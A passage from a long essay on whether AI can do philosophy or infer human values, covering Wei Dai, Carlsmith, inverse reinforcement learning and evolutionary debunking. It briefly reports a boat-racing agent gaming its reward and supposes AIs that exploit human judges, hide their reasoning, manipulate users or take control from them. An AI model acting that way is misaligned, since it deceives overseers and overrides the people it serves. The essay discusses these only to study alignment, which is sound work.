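Dai does not claim to have such a check. In the 2019 post he calls philosophy the opposite of mathematics, because a proof can settle any mathematical debate, while there may be no fixed number of rounds that would settle every philosophical one. This is hard to reconcile with the factoring analogy, because people can compare methods of factoring by their answers, but they can't compare philosophical methods that way if no amount of debate settles which philosophical answers are right.

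### Whether people start out close enough

Dai's other argument for the meta level doesn't require checking each answer. He had said that nobody could ever be sure an AI's decision theory was free of flaws, and he considered why the same worry wouldn't apply to metaphilosophy. He guessed that correct metaphilosophy might have a larger "basin of attraction" than correct decision theory, meaning that a process could begin from a wider range of starting points and still end up at the correct one. If human philosophical method is already in the right basin, an AI that starts with a rough version of it will correct the remaining mistakes as it goes.

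An old method for finding square roots starts with any guess. To find the square root of 9, it divides 9 by the guess and uses the average of the guess and the result as the next guess.

| First guess | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3.4 | 3.02 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 5.45 | 3.55 | 3.04 | 3.00 |
| −1 | −5 | −3.4 | −3.02 | −3.00 |

One of the first two starting guesses is too low and the other is too high, but both lead to 3. This is the attractive part of Dai's idea, because whoever makes the starting guess needs to know almost nothing. The third guess leads just as smoothly to −3. If the question was how long to make the sides of a square garden of nine square metres, −3 is useless, but nothing in the calculation shows this, because the guesses settle down in the same way whether they approach 3 or −3.

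Dai's evidence is that people plausibly already have a metaphilosophy that would correct itself into the right one, but don't already use a decision theory that would do the same. This has some support, since people have used argument to find fallacies in their own arguments, and few now settle questions by examining bird entrails. But everyone thinks their own tradition has improved, and they judge the improvement by standards the tradition taught them.

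Dai has since given an example of this himself. In China, the ideal of devotion to one's parents grew more extreme, until people praised as a moral example someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make medicinal broth for a sick parent. He thinks competition for status can drive such changes, and that they feel like moral progress to the people involved. He also suspects that careful, sceptical philosophy may exist only in English-speaking countries, by historical accident, and that most people learn a philosophy when young and never question it. Even if he underestimates other countries, this counts against the hope that humans in general have a self-correcting method. Some humans might still have one, but somebody would then have to identify them.

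### How anyone would know it was solved

One of the first commenters on the 2019 post said that nobody could know they had solved metaphilosophy. The commenter suggested building a series of increasingly good models of philosophical reasoning, and testing them against each other and against human reasoning that the designers had held back. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could choose actions that were acceptable under most of them. The models' answers could differ, as long as each model's answers were tolerable by the others' standards.

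Dai replied that this would make it easy to miss an error that nobody had thought to test for. There might be undiscovered classes of philosophical problems on which every model fails. He would prefer to understand philosophy at least as well as people now understand mathematics or science. He also thought it would be safer to put the best researchers and philosophers somewhere comfortable, with good rules for working together and no deadline, and let them decide when to delegate to something else.

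His objection to the models is good, but it also applies to his own standard. People trust their understanding of mathematics partly because it accounts for a huge number of proofs they had already checked. An elegant theory of philosophy might account equally well for the arguments philosophers admire, even if some of those arguments are bad.

Dai was discouraged by September 2023, when he wrote *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*. He describes moving from science to the philosophy of science, then to probability, decision theory and finally metaphilosophy, where he says he was not making much progress alone. Almost nobody else had taken up metaphilosophy. He mentions four people who had thought about it, one of whom expected the problem to be easy and had an idea that would probably solve it, but was too busy to publish it.

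A commenter who was running a company doubted that there was anything to solve, because there may be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. He thought people may be making things up based on their upbringing and surroundings. He also thought people reason very badly in long abstract chains, and said that building institutions or technology had taught him more than thinking alone could have. He expected philosophers to need something as demanding as the particle accelerators physicists need to learn about the world.

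Dai asked which philosophical questions this would clarify, and asked for examples of people who had done it successfully. Running a company does test a person's beliefs about what customers want and whom to trust. But whether a company gets rich selling chicken or goes bankrupt selling vegetarian food doesn't show whether hens matter morally.

Dai accepts that there may be no correct method and wishes more people would study that possibility. If there is none, his basin has no correct method to surround. Another commenter thought this would make the work more urgent. People can leave an AI to discover a fact they have missed, but if the right way to do philosophy depends on what people endorse, they may need to decide what they endorse before handing the job to a much smarter AI. That is a sensible reason to think about the question early, although it replaces the search for the right method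 with a negotiation over which method people want.

### Leaving it to an AI that does as it is told

All this effort may seem unnecessary to anyone who expects to have an obedient AI. Suppose an AI does what its user intends and is at least as good at philosophy as she is, and she tells it to maximise ethical goodness. If asked, she would say that goodness might include considerations she hasn't thought of, and that it doesn't mean favouring her friends. Her intention therefore already covers her own ignorance and bias, and an AI that follows it has to take them into account. On this view, nobody needs to settle metaethics in advance. The only remaining worries are that the user is selfish, that her moral outlook differs from other people's, or that an earlier, weaker AI has persuaded everyone to want something absurd.

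Dai answers that this argument works best for a user who knows that her values may be mistaken and wants to examine them. An AI can help her just by keeping her safe and giving her time. But many people have no interest in examining their values, which may change in extreme and arbitrary ways as these people compete with their neighbours. A user who is certain that goodness means obeying his ancestors doesn't intend the AI to question that. The AI must either do what he says or decide that his real values are different, which requires a view about what values are. Dai thinks that giving people like this enormous power could turn out as badly as a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals.

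Dai also argues that ignoring metaethics amounts to taking a position on it. A designer who never asks how an AI should help people think about their values is assuming that people can't be wrong about those values. That position is controversial, and Dai complains that people who work on AI safety adopt such positions with a confidence they wouldn't show about a theory of right action.

More recently, he has worried that obedience and good philosophy may conflict. A careful philosopher today would be unsure whether there are objective moral truths, and if there are, they might require an AI to do something other than serve people. An AI that reasoned well would therefore be unsure whether it should do as it is told. Training it to be completely reliable might teach it to avoid that line of thought, or to hide it. One reader suggested using separate systems, one to do philosophical research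 and others to act for people or follow instructions. The research system would then have no interests of its own to pursue. This seems promising, but the people who receive the research would still have to judge whether it is any good.

### A smaller target

Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026), agrees with Dai that AIs will need to do philosophy, but he thinks much less is needed. He has a doctorate in philosophy and works on the values of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but wrote this in a personal capacity. He thinks people don't have to solve the great philosophical questions now, or even "meta-solve" them, which means being confident of the procedure that will eventually solve them. People have never known the whole path in advance, and he thinks it's enough to take the next few steps well.

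Carlsmith calls the philosophy he wants "human-like" because there may be no objectively correct kind. For example, there may be several ways to extend people's existing moral practices to the question of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, none of them mistaken. People could still care which way an AI chose. Different humans would extend their practices differently, and he compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should do with the question of whom it should obey, but leaves both open. This is a clear case of relocated difficulty, although leaving the questions open is less of a problem for his proposal because he isn't trying to build an AI that rules the world.

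He argues that most philosophical mistakes are not catastrophic, and that an AI doesn't need much philosophy to work out that it shouldn't kill everyone. His main exception is manipulation. An AI that can predict how people will react to whatever it says needs a way to tell which kinds of influence are acceptable, and philosophers have no good account of this. The AI can't always settle the matter by asking people, because the way it asks can determine their answer. Suppose the meat-eater has an AI that plans his meals, and it is about to ask whether he would like to stop buying chicken. It can predict that he'll say yes if it mentions the sheds first and no if it mentions the price first. To ask him fairly, it must already have decided which way of influencing him is acceptable.

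Carlsmith expects very advanced AIs to be capable of human-like philosophy, since they'll be better than people at nearly everything. He thinks it will be harder to make sure they reason that way. Predictions about the distant future are similarly hard to check, but forecasters can practise on short-range ones and see how they did. In ethics, people can find out what everyone came to believe, but not whether those beliefs were right. He suggests training AIs on excellent examples of philosophical reasoning, especially from people facing a real decision, and having the best human judges evaluate the results. Researchers could also let AIs reflect on their own principles in a contained setting and watch what happens, examine how the AIs reach their conclusions, and use AIs to help with all of this.

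In a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* the next day, Dai objected that these tools may not be good enough. Human feedback is slow and expensive, and it has no trustworthy foundation in philosophy. An AI optimised hard enough to please human judges may learn to exploit their weaknesses. It could also look philosophically competent while missing something important. Philosophers disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Designers would have to impose their own tradition on everyone, reproduce the full range of human philosophies, or find some compromise, and Dai finds none of these acceptable.

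His last objection is the hardest to answer, but it is also awkward for Dai. If most ways of doing philosophy are wrong, the hope that people already start in the right basin looks rather weak. Carlsmith can at least say that his AIs would leave people able to notice mistakes later, though it is uncertain whether they would, particularly if the mistakes concern manipulation. Dai fears that by the time people saw that AIs were better than them at most things but worse at philosophy, it would be too late to stop. He later added that there might be a way out if the AIs recognised this themselves and saw why it mattered.

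Another reader warned against making reflective equilibrium part of the definition of human-like philosophy, because some philosophers think it is the wrong method. Carlsmith had described it only as typical. Still, someone has to choose which examples count as excellent, and a person who thinks moral intuitions are mostly prejudice would choose very different ones.

### Philosophy as one more science

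The Oxford logician Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy is a science, though not a natural one, and that it differs from other sciences no more than they differ from each other. Its methods overlap with theirs, and it advances through small contributions from thousands of people, some great and some mediocre. *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (April 2026) argues that, on this view, if machines can do the other sciences, they should be able to do philosophy too, with many copies working on small problems at once. The post's author thinks Dai is more likely to be right, but wanted people to hear the other side.

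A commenter replied that mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, the idealised method of prediction that Corlouer took as a model. These are imperfect descriptions of how the subjects work, but philosophy has nothing close to them. If philosophy is just another science, it is odd that people understand it so much less well. Williamson could answer that scientists did excellent work for centuries without such a description.

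Newcomb's problem, which comes up in the same discussion, shows how philosophical disputes can survive evidence that would end other disputes. A very reliable predictor offers someone two boxes. One visibly contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected the person to take only that box, and otherwise nothing. People who take one box usually leave with $1 million, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000. One commenter was astonished that anyone could admit this and still recommend taking both. Another pointed out that defenders of taking both have always admitted it. They think the contents are already fixed, so taking both gains an extra $1,000 whatever is inside. Both sides agree about who gets richer but disagree about whether that shows who chose rationally, so comparing winnings can't settle their dispute the way checking a multiplication settles whether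 the answer is right.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* is more hopeful, for three reasons. Philosophy doesn't require experiments, so AIs could do it quickly. Superintelligent AIs could devise clever ways to produce AIs that are good at it. And humans presumably know some philosophical truths, so a machine could imitate whatever enables them to know these. But without experiments, philosophy also lacks one of the main ways of discovering mistakes. The third reason is fair but incomplete, because someone has to identify the humans who know the truths before a machine can imitate them.

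A reader of the Forethought piece raised the problem that good reasoning where people can verify the answers may differ from good reasoning where they can't. The author had anticipated this and replied that the proposal seems to get about as close to the right answers as anyone can. That may be true, but the best available method could still be very poor.

### What machines can show so far

AI developers can train a model in mathematics by setting it problems with known answers, or by having a proof assistant check each step, and rewarding it when it succeeds. OpenAI has published new mathematics by one of its models, and a mathematician who distrusts the model can still check the arguments, or have a program check any that are fully formal. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for philosophy. Developers could count how often philosophers approve of a model's arguments, but that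 would measure persuasiveness as much as progress.

Impossibility proofs are one kind of moral philosophy in which people can check a machine's work line by line. Such a proof shows that several principles, each of which looks reasonable, can't all be true. For example, the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no rule for making social choices can always respect both unanimous preferences and a minimal right of individuals to decide their own affairs. These proofs are usually short, and the hard part is finding principles whose conflict is surprising.

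One writer on AI tried to automate philosophical reasoning by asking Claude for new impossibility proofs in three separate sessions. The first result was that being unsure which theory of population ethics is right doesn't avoid a known impossibility theorem in that field. The writer found this somewhat interesting but fairly obvious. The second result followed entirely from a definition. The third concerned how an AI ought to behave and was a special case of Sen's theorem. The writer had not checked the proofs carefully. A reader who had used language models for formal philosophy said they were surprisingly bad at it, even at following arguments and finding counterexamples. He suggested that their training text contains far more bad philosophy than bad mathematics.

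Three attempts are too few to show much, and newer models may do better. The writer could have used a proof assistant to check whether the proofs were valid, but not whether they were worth having. Even a very good proof would get the friends no further than the arguments about dogs and pigs did. It could show the meat-eater that his beliefs about hens are inconsistent, but not which of them to give up.

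## Inferring human values from behaviour and psychology

If a machine can't work out by argument whether hens matter, it could instead watch the two friends and infer what each wants. Economists have done something like this since the 1930s and 1940s, when Paul Samuelson proposed inferring people's preferences from their choices. AI researchers call their version inverse reinforcement learning.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores each action a machine might take in each situation, and the machine learns by trial and error to get a high total. Good reward functions are hard to write. One machine trained on a boat-racing game never finished the course because it found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Stuart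 Russell described the problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published early algorithms for it in 2000. A machine that watched a careful driver might infer that she wants to arrive soon but cares more about not hitting anybody. It could then drive on roads she has never seen, and perhaps drive better than she does, which it couldn't do by copying her.

The early algorithms assumed that people choose almost perfectly. Many later ones assume "noisy" or Boltzmann rationality, which means that people are more likely to choose better options but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of choosing option *a* is proportional to exp(β × R(*a*)), where R is the reward and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose a woman drinks tea on 70% of mornings and coffee on 30%. If β is 1, her reward for tea must be higher than for coffee by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 units. If β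 is 2, the difference is only about 0.42. Her mistakes are useful evidence, because someone who often picks the worse drink presumably doesn't mind it much. But if she has coffee only when she visits her mother, who never buys tea, the 30% reflects what her mother buys more than what she herself prefers.

An assistance game gives the person a more active role. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, describe it as a cooperative variant of inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine is uncertain about the values it should serve and learns them by working with people. Suppose a machine is making someone a drink. The right drink has a value of 10, the wrong one has a value of 0, and the bother of asking subtracts 1. If the machine is 60% confident that the person wants tea, pouring tea has an expected value of 6 and asking has a value of 9, so it asks.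 At 95% confidence, pouring tea has an expected value of 9.5, so it pours. A machine like this has a reason to accept correction, because it's trying to satisfy wishes that the person knows better than it does. However, the calculation assumes that the person's answer is true.

### Tea, coffee and three kinds of person

If a man drinks tea every morning and never drinks coffee, most people would conclude that he prefers tea. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much such conclusions depend on an assumption about how people choose.

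They model a person as a reward function, R, and a planner, *p*. The reward function represents what the person wants, and the planner represents how the person chooses, including every bias and mistake. Applying the planner to the reward function gives a policy, π, which is a complete list of what the person does in each situation. An observer sees only the policy. A pair (*p*, R) is compatible with the policy if *p*(R) = π, and at least three pairs are compatible with the man's morning behaviour.

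| Person | How he chooses | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What he drinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational tea lover | Takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Perfectly irrational coffee lover | Takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Creature of habit | Takes tea, whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tea |

To please the three men, a machine would have to bring tea to the first and coffee to the second, while the third wouldn't care which he got. Watching them for longer wouldn't reveal this difference, because all three will have tea tomorrow. Moving the teapot or paying them to switch wouldn't reveal it either. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows what a person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn from their behaviour.

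Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. This is true because one planner ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any account of what a person wants. They call this an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

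Being cautious doesn't remove the risk. Suppose the drink the man wants is worth 1 and the other is worth −1. A machine that always brings tea loses 2 if he wants coffee, which is the maximum possible loss. A machine that tosses a coin gets 0 on average, so it loses 1 whichever drink he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem from Tom Everitt and colleagues which shows that, for any policy, there is a reward function on which the machine loses at least half the maximum.

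### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't pick out the right pair. This holds even though "he likes tea" looks simpler than "he loves coffee and always does the opposite of what he wants", which nobody seriously believes. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and argue as follows.

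1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the person's policy by applying the planner to the reward function. This takes a very short program, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Given the policy, a very short program can also build each of the three kinds of pair in the table. For the creature of habit, it says "follow this policy and want nothing". For the rational person, it says "give 1 to whatever this policy does and 0 to everything else, then take the highest". The irrational person is the same with both signs reversed.
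3. So these three pairs are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.
4. The same reversal works on every other pair. If a person wants R and chooses by planner *p*, then someone who wants exactly the opposite and chooses in exactly the opposite way behaves identically, and describing them takes hardly any more code.

One of the simple pairs might well be right about tea, but none of them sensibly describes a whole person. The rational pair implies that someone who locks himself out wanted to be locked out. Most people would say that he wanted to get in but forgot his keys, and a full version of that explanation has to describe how his memory fails.

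Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any account people would find reasonable is more complicated than the three simple ones. In one set of experiments, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person has to include the size of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about a well-known puzzle in decision theory, their answers differed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A reasonable account of someone's biases therefore also contains information about whoever judges which choices are irrational.

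This last part is a conjecture, because nobody has defined "reasonable" exactly. But step 4 doesn't depend on it, and a method that can't distinguish what someone wants from the exact opposite has a serious flaw even without the conjecture.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so somebody could try to solve this problem by designing a language in which the right pair is a single symbol, but they would have to know the right pair first. Counting a program's running time as well as its length makes little difference. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complicated would exclude the three simple pairs, but it should still allow mixtures of them, such as one that describes a person as acting from habit in half of all situations and rationally in the rest.

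Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a machine needs normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. One such assumption is that people usually get what they want when the choice is easy and familiar. This rules out the hypothesis that a man who never drinks coffee loves it, but nothing he does could show that the assumption is true of him.

A machine also needs such assumptions to recognise manipulation. Suppose an advertisement gets the tea drinker to switch to coffee. His behaviour fits two explanations equally well: he now wants coffee, or he still wants tea and the advertisement manipulated him. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that assigns a very low probability to the first explanation may still have an incentive to change him, if the new wants would be easy enough to satisfy. They add that a machine serving an irrational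 person's preferences would take control away from him. This weakens the case for assistance games, because the machine has a reason to ask only while it expects the answers to be useful.

### What later work can identify

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two ways to make models of human choice less wrong: adding details by hand and trying to learn from data how people choose. Owain Evans and colleagues took the first approach in 2015, with models that infer someone's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. If a man keeps buying doughnuts on the way to the gym, a model that assumes noisy rationality will infer that he really wants doughnuts, while one that allows for short-sightedness can infer that he wants to lose weight.

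Armstrong and Mindermann describe a promising early attempt at the second approach. The method starts with a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit the behaviour of someone who is systematically irrational. It assumes that people are fairly close to noisily rational and needs some supervised training. If that training uses examples of people whose wants are already known, someone has to supply that knowledge.

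*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out which reward functions are consistent with observed behaviour under several popular models of choice, and which kinds of error in those models do no harm. It concludes that nobody can realistically expect to remove all the ambiguity and error, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what an observer can infer about someone who is still finding out what he likes, such as a new user of a film service who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. They first assume only that his average loss, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks towards zero as he learns. They prove that an observer can then find out which option he prefers, but can't in general learn how much he likes the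 others. For example, seeing a man choose tea every day doesn't show whether he finds coffee disgusting or just as nice.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if the learner instead becomes noisily rational over time, an observer can estimate how much he likes each option, using a calculation like the one for the woman who drank tea on 70% of mornings. The estimate depends on the model's assumptions about people's slips, and the researchers acknowledge that the model doesn't capture the real limits of human rationality.

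Behaviour also depends on what people believe and how much they care about the future. A man who eats bacon every day against his doctor's advice may not care much about living long. He may care but give little weight to anything more than a week away, or he may simply think the doctor is wrong. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone can't determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discounting of the future without further restrictions. Beliefs are easier to identify when the reward is known, as when a server in a sport gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. This works well in sport because everyone agrees what counts as winning, but there is no agreed way to score the outcome for the friends at dinner.

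Perhaps a machine could learn more by experimenting on people. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a person who repeatedly chooses between options with uncertain results and updates his beliefs correctly, except that he sometimes misperceives the results. Suppose half the meals at a café are good, but he remembers 40% of the bad ones as good. He will think that 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70% of the meals are good. An unbiased customer at a café where 70% of the meals are good would behave the same way, so someone who sees only their choices can only guess which of them is biased.

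Biechy and colleagues get a better result for confirmation bias, which makes people more likely to dismiss bad news the more confident they already are. A person with this bias may return to the worse café forever. If a machine spoils enough of a customer's meals in a row, he will give up on the café if he is unbiased, but keep coming back if he is biased and was confident enough at the start. His next choice then identifies the bias, with an error that can be made arbitrarily small. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on belief. For example, someone who overlooks some of the good meals but notices every bad one will leave at the same point as an unbiased customer.

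This is progress, but the test assumes that good meals are all the customer wants. If he keeps coming back because he is fond of the owner, the machine will classify his loyalty as confirmation bias.

### Looking inside the head

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest examining how a person reaches a choice. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a full house. Only one hand that Bob could plausibly hold beats it, but he has been playing very confidently. She decides to call. She may want the money and think, from the cards, that she'll probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win a lot, and think from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, but the steps leading to it differ, so someone who could read those steps might be able to tell what she wants.

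But they would have to know what the steps mean. If Alice were a computer program, a variable might be labelled as her estimate of Bob's strength, based on his behaviour, but the label could be wrong, and brains don't have labels. They could watch Alice play when she already knows Bob's cards, but interpreting her play would again require normative assumptions.

Muehlhauser and Helm give good reasons not to rely on asking people what they value. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women's faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give some of the men the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Very few noticed the swap, and the rest readily gave reasons. Some men who had picked a solemn-looking woman said "I like her smile". If people invent reasons this easily, a machine in an assistance game should be careful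 about their answers too.

Muehlhauser and Helm put more hope in neuroeconomics, the study of how brains make choices. Neuroscientists have found neurons in primates that fire faster when the animal expects more value from an option. They have also found more than one valuation process. A "model-free" process repeats whatever worked before, much as a habit does. A "model-based" process predicts an action's outcome and evaluates it. When people choose inconsistently, the two processes may be valuing the options differently.

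This would help with the tea drinker, who may reach for tea because it was nice last year, although he would value coffee more if he stopped to think. That explanation is much more believable than perfect irrationality, and brain research might be able to confirm it. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that each person's model-based process may contain a fairly consistent set of hidden values that researchers could extract directly. They prefer this process because people who understood their own brains would probably endorse it over the "blind" and "stupid" habits that compete with it.

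That preference is a normative assumption. It seems right about tea, but a clerk might carefully reason himself into informing on his neighbour and then find, at the door of the police station, that he can't go in. His habits may be better than his plan. Neuroscientists could discover which process stopped him, but they couldn't tell from a brain scan whether it was weakness or decency.

Other proposals start from particular drives. Gopal Sarma and Nick Hay look to values that humans share with other mammals. Such a theory could help explain why people everywhere look after their children, and might give AI designers a shorter list of values to start from. But mammals also fight over rank, and in some species males kill the young of their rivals. Someone has to decide to leave those drives out, and biology doesn't supply a reason for doing so.

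Steven Byrnes studies the brain's social drives with AI safety in mind. If researchers understood how the brain produces sympathy, they might be able to build something similar into a machine. That would be valuable, since it's hard to imagine human morality without sympathy. But people also have drives towards envy and revenge. Copying every drive would produce a machine that enjoys a rival's failure, so a designer would have to decide which drives are good. Hare had the same difficulty with Ruth's spiteful neighbour.

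Armstrong's later research agenda gives the person's own opinion more influence. It aims to combine many partial preferences, each about a limited comparison, using the person's meta-preferences. Suppose the meat-eater's wish for chicken instead of risotto has a strength of 3, and his wish that the hen not suffer has a strength of 4. The second wish is stronger, so he should have risotto. But he also wishes he were less sentimental, and if this halves the weight of his sympathy, the chicken wins by 3 to 2. On other days he wishes he didn't ignore things just because they happen out of sight. If this doubles the halved weight, his sympathy is back at 4 and he should have risotto.

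Both meta-preferences are his own. Whoever combines them must decide how much each one counts and whether he has to hold it every day for it to count. This is probably a better problem than the original one, because he can at least be asked about it. As in other cases, though, the difficulty has moved, and the dispute over the hen is now about how to weigh his opinions of his own sympathy.

### Defining values by their evolution

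The online post *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes a more ambitious scientific definition of human values as an alternative to CEV. It defines them as the evolved moral intuitions, and more basic likings such as that for flowers, that the great majority of people share. Where people disagree, the definition gives no answer. It also allows for values that depend on circumstances. For example, if people who grew up in danger consistently care more about social cohesion than about freedom, and this pattern is an evolved response, the definition includes the whole pattern.

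A critic in the comments replied that tribalism and the love of power evolved too, and that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. The author answered that in a world of eight billion people and nuclear weapons, it makes sense to extend the "tribe" to the whole species and its pets, which apparently leaves out farm animals such as hens. That may be good advice, but it revises what evolution produced because the author thinks some results are better than others.

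The author also wants to set moral realism aside and treat the matter as engineering, but the definition leads to firm moral conclusions. One is that giving moral weight to AI systems is a "category error", because they are built by people rather than produced by evolution. Someone who thinks a machine capable of suffering would matter, however it came to exist, is unlikely to accept the definition once they see this.

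### Explanations that undermine what they explain

A successful evolutionary explanation of people's values might give them a reason to doubt those values. Dale and Saad illustrate this with an example based on one by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In the example, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that somebody once gave you a pill designed to make you believe this. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Proponents of evolutionary debunking arguments compare natural selection to the pill. They claim that it strongly influenced what people value, and that it favoured whatever helped people to reproduce, whether or not it was right.

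Natural selection shaped eyes and ears too, but people have reason to trust them because an animal that fails to see a cliff will probably die. Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* explains the debunkers' worry that nothing similar would have guided people's attitudes towards independent facts about value. A parent who loves her children will probably have more grandchildren whether or not love is objectively good.

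Some of these arguments are local: they target only certain values. François Jaquet argues that people aren't justified in favouring their own species, because they do so out of the same tendencies that make them tribal. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer think evolutionary explanations undermine the case for egoism but not for universal benevolence. Global arguments, such as those of Joyce and Sharon Street, target all moral values.

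The vegetarian will probably like Jaquet's argument, since it explains why her friend is so sure that hens don't matter. But he can answer that she pities hens because evolution made people tender towards small, helpless creatures with round eyes, and that this instinct misfires on hens. If both explanations are true, both friends may have to doubt their views. To claim that only his instinct is a distortion, she needs a reason to think hens matter that doesn't come from either instinct.

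Guy Kahane thinks local arguments generally face a problem like this. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), he argues that using them in normative ethics is incompatible with the more sweeping global argument. A utilitarian who debunks the belief in rights because it evolved has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to the belief that suffering is bad. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would answer that selection doesn't favour caring equally about strangers, so people must have come to believe in impartiality some other way. That helps defend the impartial part of their view, but not the belief that suffering is bad, because selection did much to shape people's horror of pain.

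Kahane also points out that debunking arguments presuppose objectivism, the view that moral facts don't depend on what people think. Explaining the history of table manners doesn't debunk them, because the rules of etiquette are whatever people take them to be. Street concludes that moral facts, like the rules of etiquette, depend on people's attitudes.

Dale and Saad doubt that this gives complete protection. Suppose moral truth is whatever a person would accept after learning all the facts and reflecting. If he would stop believing that wasting food is always wrong once he learned how that belief evolved, then its evolution is evidence against it even on this view. They also mention a more conservative reply, that an argument that would overturn most of what we believe is more likely to contain a mistake than to be right. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* tries to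 identify the mistake. It argues that the central claim of these arguments has two meanings, one plausibly true but irrelevant to whether moral beliefs are justified, and the other relevant but false.

None of this is much of a problem for someone who only wants to know what people want. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar, but the man still wants sugar in his tea. A theory of what people want must also include their tribal wants, though, unless there is a reason to leave them out. If the reason is that tribalism is wrong, the theory depends on a moral belief, and debunkers will ask where that belief came from.

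Dale and Saad are more worried about what an AI would do with these arguments. An AI that had correctly inferred people's values might still read a debunking argument and abandon them. If it accepted Jaquet's argument against favouring one's own species, it might also reject special concern for friends and family, which has tribal origins too. Researchers can't easily use inverse reinforcement learning to teach the right response, because experts disagree about what it is. Dale and Saad think an AI should err towards changing its values too little, since people can correct an omission later, while a wrong change could make a safe AI dangerous. They suggest giving power to a group of AIs with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of them agreed. Because the group would do nothing when it disagreed, this is a poor arrangement for driving a car, but it seems sensible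 for choices that can wait.

### Assumptions that nearly everyone shares

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. Since behaviour and simplicity aren't enough to produce such judgements, people must be relying on shared normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few minimal assumptions, together with enough data, would let a machine infer the rest.

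A few assumptions help a lot in working out what the tea drinker wants. Suppose a machine assumes that people usually get what they want in easy, familiar choices, that someone who grimaces at a drink and pours it away doesn't like it, and that people judge better when they're sober and awake. The first assumption rules out the possibility that the man is a perfectly irrational coffee lover. If somebody serves him coffee by mistake and he pours it away, the second counts against the possibility that he drinks tea only out of habit. Hardly anyone would object to these assumptions, and even people who doubt them in theory rely on them in daily life. They aren't specific to tea, so the machine can also use them to learn about people's preferences in music, housework and holidays.

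The assumptions don't have to be perfect either, as long as the machine treats them as likely rather than certain. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a wrong model of what someone wants can lead a machine to make disastrous decisions with great confidence. The error would also be hard to notice, because every compatible pair predicts the same behaviour. The machine would have to treat complaints as evidence that its model is wrong, which requires the further assumption that people who object to what it does usually have a reason. This assumption is also modest, but a machine that models someone as irrational may discount his complaints along with everything else he says.

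The two friends could probably agree on all of this and let the machine choose their drinks. But the meat-eater always leaves the room when somebody shows a film about chicken farms. The vegetarian thinks he is avoiding facts that would change his mind, and that the machine should therefore work out what he would want if he watched. The meat-eater thinks he already knows roughly what happens on farms and leaves because the films are unpleasant, just as he would leave during a film of an operation he was glad to have had. The friends agree about what he does, and may even agree about what his brain is doing when he does it, but they disagree about whether the film would inform him or merely upset him. The machine has to assume one or the other to infer what he values.

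## Training language models on general principles or on particular judgements

A machine can't tell from the meat-eater's behaviour whether a film about chicken farms would inform him or merely upset him, but other people might teach it to. Suppose volunteers watch recordings of strangers who walk out of films or leave letters from the bank unopened, and write down what each stranger seems to want. The machine could learn from these notes how to interpret behaviour, and then interpret the meat-eater's. If the volunteers made systematic mistakes, other people could teach the machine to tell good notes from bad ones, and any mistakes in that teaching could be corrected in the same way.

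This helps only if a machine can learn a general standard more easily than the verdicts the standard is supposed to produce. One participant in an online discussion of the idea had a hunch that there are fewer concepts to choose from at higher levels, so a machine should find the right one faster and be able to use it more widely. But the participant also doubted that people give good feedback about general standards, since their advice on how to handle one case may not suit others.

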